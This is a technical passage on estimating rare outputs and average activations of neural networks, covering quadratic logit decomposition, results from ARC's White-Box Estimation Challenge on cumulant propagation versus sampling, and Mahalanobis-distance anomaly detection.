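Surprise accounting provides some protection against choosing a rotation that gives a misleading estimate. If we try 1,024 angles and keep the one we like best, specifying that choice adds 10 bits to the total surprise. Suppose the network has run 100 times without failing. The misleading estimate makes that record only 0.26 bits less surprising than the correct estimate does, which doesn't make up for the 10 bits.

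The protection is weaker when savings elsewhere have already offset the basis's parameter count. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 parameters, and one could adjust a few of them to lower a particular estimate without adding to the count. It is safer to choose the basis before looking at the question, using a criterion that doesn't depend on the answer. It also helps if a critic can extend the argument. In the two-neuron example, adding the one missing covariance between the rotated axes corrects the estimate.

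### One direction and many synthetic samples

Quadratic logit decomposition applies these ideas to a single direction. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced it in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* to estimate how often a model's top choice is a particular, very unlikely token.

The method runs the model on $n$ random inputs and records the vectors that the last weight matrix turns into scores, one score per token. After whitening these vectors, it chooses a unit direction $d$ and splits each one into two parts:

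$$u^{(i)} = a^{(i)}d + b^{(i)},$$

where $b^{(i)}$ is perpendicular to $d$. Whitening ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated. The method then presumes that they are independent, so that any $a$ could have occurred with any $b$. Combining them in every possible way gives $n^2$ synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target token:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)}d + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}.$$

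Here $S$ is the set of vectors for which the target token has the highest score. The method doesn't need to check all $n^2$ combinations. For a fixed $b$, every score is a linear function of $a$, so the values of $a$ that produce the target form an interval. After sorting the $a^{(i)}$, the method can quickly count those inside the interval.

The benefit depends heavily on the choice of direction $d$. Suppose the target appears when $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ exceeds 4.5, where $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normal variables. The true probability is $3.4\times10^{-6}$, so 10,000 ordinary samples would contain 0.034 cases on average. If $d$ lies along $x$, the 100 million synthetic samples contain an average of 340. If $d$ lies along the sum, $a$ alone determines the output, so recombining it with different values of $b$ adds no information. The same happens if $d$ is perpendicular to the sum, because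 $b$ then determines the output. Wu and Hilton therefore look for a direction for which the two parts contribute about equally to the rare output.

The presumption of independence can fail even after whitening, which only removes covariances. For the rotated sparse sources $u$ and $v$, the probability that both exceed 3 is 2.4 percent. Splitting the vector into $u$ and $v$ and recombining the parts gives 0.23 percent, because this loses their tendency to be active together. Splitting along one of the original sources would give the right probability.

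In ARC's comparison, methods that extrapolate from activations in this way did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. So a presumption of independence can be useful on a trained language model, though we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the choice of direction.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The contest that ARC announced in June 2026 and ran with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides much larger tests of which statistics are worth tracking. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of every neuron in its last layer. The programs could use sampling. The score is the mean squared error times the fraction of the computing budget used, with fractions below 0.1 counted as 0.1, so lower scores are better. In both phases, the budget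 was enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variants of sampling tended to do best on the Phase 1 networks, which had 32 layers of 256 neurons. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The scores below come from public leaderboards and entrants' own tests, but the prizes depend on a separate evaluation with new networks.

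Several entrants tested changes of coordinates. In Phase 1, *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) propagated means and covariances and added corrections fitted on other random networks. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) also tracked part of the third-order table. In Phase 2, *Everything we tried* (504aldo) tracked third-order cumulants in a compressed form based on Wu and colleagues' algorithm.

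| Change | Tested by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct covariances along 32 principal axes instead of with neuron-based terms | Henry | Error 15 times as high |
| Use sampling along the leading principal axes and propagation along the rest, or the reverse | Henry | Error at least 8% higher than with sampling alone |
| Restrict the third-order table to 64 shared axes | Pepper | Error 2.2 times as high |
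| Give each older part of the third-order table its own smaller basis | 504aldo | 1.8 times less computation, but 17 times less accurate |
| Put all the older parts in one shared basis | 504aldo | 23% less computation, error about 3% higher |

### Principal axes helped less than expected

Principal axes looked promising because the activations of these networks concentrate in fewer directions in deeper layers. Henry measured this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The ratio is 256 if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. It fell from 128 in the first layer to 5.2 in the last.

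Jacob Hilton had suggested this might help white-box methods match sampling. Henry tested a combination of the two, using one method for the leading principal directions and the other for the rest. It failed because the sampling error was concentrated in the same leading directions as the activations. The remaining directions contained only about 1.7 percent of that error, so estimating them perfectly would have made little difference. Propagation was less accurate than sampling along the leading direction.

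The correction along principal axes also had a plausible motivation, since the top 32 directions contained 72 percent of the third-order structure by Henry's measure. Adding the correction to the existing neuron-based terms did not help, and using it instead of them gave very bad results. These results are not a clean comparison of the two bases, because the neuron-based terms follow from the Hermite expansion of the activation function and the principal-axis correction had no such derivation. Henry concludes that this correction fails, but leaves open whether a better one could work in the same basis.

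Even rotating the inputs raised the error, by 12 to 21 percent for random rotations and by 5 to 9 percent for rotations aligned with the network's most sensitive directions. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so a rotation doesn't change the true average. But Henry's sampling method used points evenly spread along each coordinate, and rotating them disturbed this pattern.

### Compressing the third-order table

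Compression worked better when it depended on how many layers earlier the correlations arose. Each activation step creates new third-order dependence, which later weight matrices carry forward. The new dependence involves individual neurons, so it occupies the full space, but it concentrates in fewer directions as it passes through more layers.

In Pepper's published third-order tables for ten networks, Henry found that a basis of 64 principal axes retained only 25 percent of the structure in the first layer, but 90 percent by layer 8 and nearly all of it by layer 24.

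504aldo used the same pattern to reduce computation. It put dependence that had passed through more than four layers into a shared basis of 384 directions, out of 1,024. After seven layers, the dependence moved to a set of 224 directions within that basis. The program finds the directions itself for each network, so they add computation rather than description length. Finding a separate basis for each older part requires repeating that work, which is one reason sharing did better. When 504aldo forced the whole table, including its newest parts, into 512 directions, the error was 14 times as high.

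The size of what a basis leaves out is a poor predictor of how much the error will grow. Pepper's 64 shared axes retained 95 percent of the table's squared size, yet the error more than doubled. With 16 axes, it was 10 times as high. 504aldo found that using 256 directions instead of 384 raised the error by 22 percent. Testing on too few networks can also easily lead to choosing the wrong number of directions. For the oldest dependence, a basis of 192 directions seemed best on two networks, but 224 was better on eight.

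### Which entries of the table matter

The activation step mainly uses third-order cumulants with a repeated neuron, $\kappa(z_i,z_i,z_j)$. For 256 neurons there are 65,536 of these, compared with 2.8 million distinct entries in the full third-order cumulant table. Pepper tracked only the repeated-neuron entries, which used about 1.5 percent of the Phase 1 budget, because tracking the full table exactly would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times that budget.

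But the next layer's entries also depend on cumulants of three different neurons. In deep layers, Pepper's approximation explained only about half of the variation in the true entries, while the full calculation explained 93 percent. When Henry used true cumulants to correct one step at layer 8, correcting the entries with repeated neurons reduced the error from $3.8\times10^{-6}$ to $2.1\times10^{-6}$, and correcting the whole table reduced it to $0.9\times10^{-6}$. In 504aldo's tests, keeping only the repeated entries for older dependence raised the error 45-fold. So in neuron coordinates, the activation function needs a small set of entries, but an estimator can't propagate those entries without the others.

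Fourth-order cumulants were easier to approximate. 504aldo found that most of the useful fourth-order information was proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. Adding this information roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026; jamesrahenry is Henry's forum name) describes a similar method by the entrant Team Puffi. It rebuilds the fourth-order cumulants from at most four patterns derived from the covariances. Its error was 48 percent lower than that of full fourth-order propagation, and it used about 1/200 of the computation.

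These shortcuts reuse information the estimator already has, so they add few parameters. But both rely on constants fitted to other random networks. A trained network may not follow the same pattern, and there may be no collection of similar networks to fit new constants on.

### Better statistics can give worse estimates

Henry found that a basis that gives more accurate covariances doesn't always give a more accurate final estimate. Propagating means and covariances through all 32 layers gave an error of $6.0\times10^{-5}$. Replacing the estimated covariances with the true ones at every layer increased the error to $1.0\times10^{-4}$, while replacing only the means reduced it to $1.6\times10^{-6}$. Errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means, so correcting only the covariances made the result worse.

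Pepper's estimator behaved differently, because training had adapted its parts to one another. Supplying the true means alone hardly changed its error, and supplying the true second moments alone reduced it by a factor of about three. Supplying both reduced it from $2.1\times10^{-5}$ to $0.8\times10^{-6}$. One of the most useful learned components added an error to the covariances that compensated for errors elsewhere. Another component used 61 percent of the billed computation, but removing it changed the error by only 0.02 percent.

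A test that measures only how well each basis reproduces the covariances could favour the basis that gives worse final estimates. So the comparison has to include the whole calculation, with any fitted corrections refitted for each basis.

### Cumulants against sampling

None of the published cumulant methods beat the best samplers in Phase 1. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran each network on a fixed set of well-spread inputs and scored $1.55\times10^{-7}$. Henry's estimator scored $9.97\times10^{-7}$, and Pepper's scored $1.95\times10^{-6}$. Team Puffi scored $0.91\times10^{-7}$ by running well-spread inputs and then correcting the result with cumulants from the early layers, a correction that reduced the error by 17.6 percent. According to a test that jamesrahenry describes, an estimator with the true means and covariances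 at every layer would have scored about $0.55\times10^{-7}$. Second-order information would therefore have been enough to beat Team Puffi's score if someone could have computed it accurately.

The order reversed on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2. Covariance propagation had an error of $3.9\times10^{-6}$. Tracking third-order cumulants reduced it to $4.5\times10^{-8}$, and the fourth-order shortcut reduced it to $2.3\times10^{-8}$. After reducing the computation, 504aldo scored about 200 times better than ordinary sampling and ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. The ratio of depth to width had fallen from 1/8 to 1/64, which favours cumulant methods, so the improvement came from the shape of the networks as well as the choice of statistics.

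The contest can't test learned features, because its networks are untrained. There are no concepts in their activations for a sparse autoencoder to recover.

### Detecting unusual activations

Anomaly detection could provide such a test on trained networks. One use ARC has in mind is mechanistic anomaly detection, which starts with an argument that explains why a network does well on ordinary inputs. A detector then flags a new input as unusual if that argument doesn't account for the network's behaviour on it.

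A simple version fits a Gaussian distribution to ordinary activations and scores each new one by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which measures how unlikely the activation is given the usual means and covariances. Like other calculations that use the full covariance matrix, this distance doesn't change if we rotate the axes, and in fact no invertible linear map changes it.

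The choice of basis matters when the detector ignores some covariances. Suppose two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The activation $(2,2)$ is fairly ordinary, while $(2,-2)$ is extremely unusual. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. A detector that tracks only the neurons' variances gives both a score of 8. After a 45-degree rotation, a detector that tracks only variances gives the correct scores.

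SAE features can change the result even when the detector uses every covariance, because the encoder is nonlinear. With these features, the detector might catch an unusual combination of concepts that looks ordinary in neuron coordinates. But it could also miss an anomaly in a direction the dictionary doesn't represent, because that anomaly would appear only in the reconstruction error. A fair comparison would have to score that error too. It would also need enough data, because the covariance matrix of 24,576 features has no inverse unless there are more activations than features.

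No published experiment appears to have made a controlled comparison of neurons, rotated axes and learned features as coordinates for the same estimate. Such an experiment would use one trained network and give each method the same amount of computation, including what it needs to find its basis. It would also have to use the same rule for all three to choose which correlations to track, since a good choice of correlations could otherwise be mistaken for an advantage of the basis.
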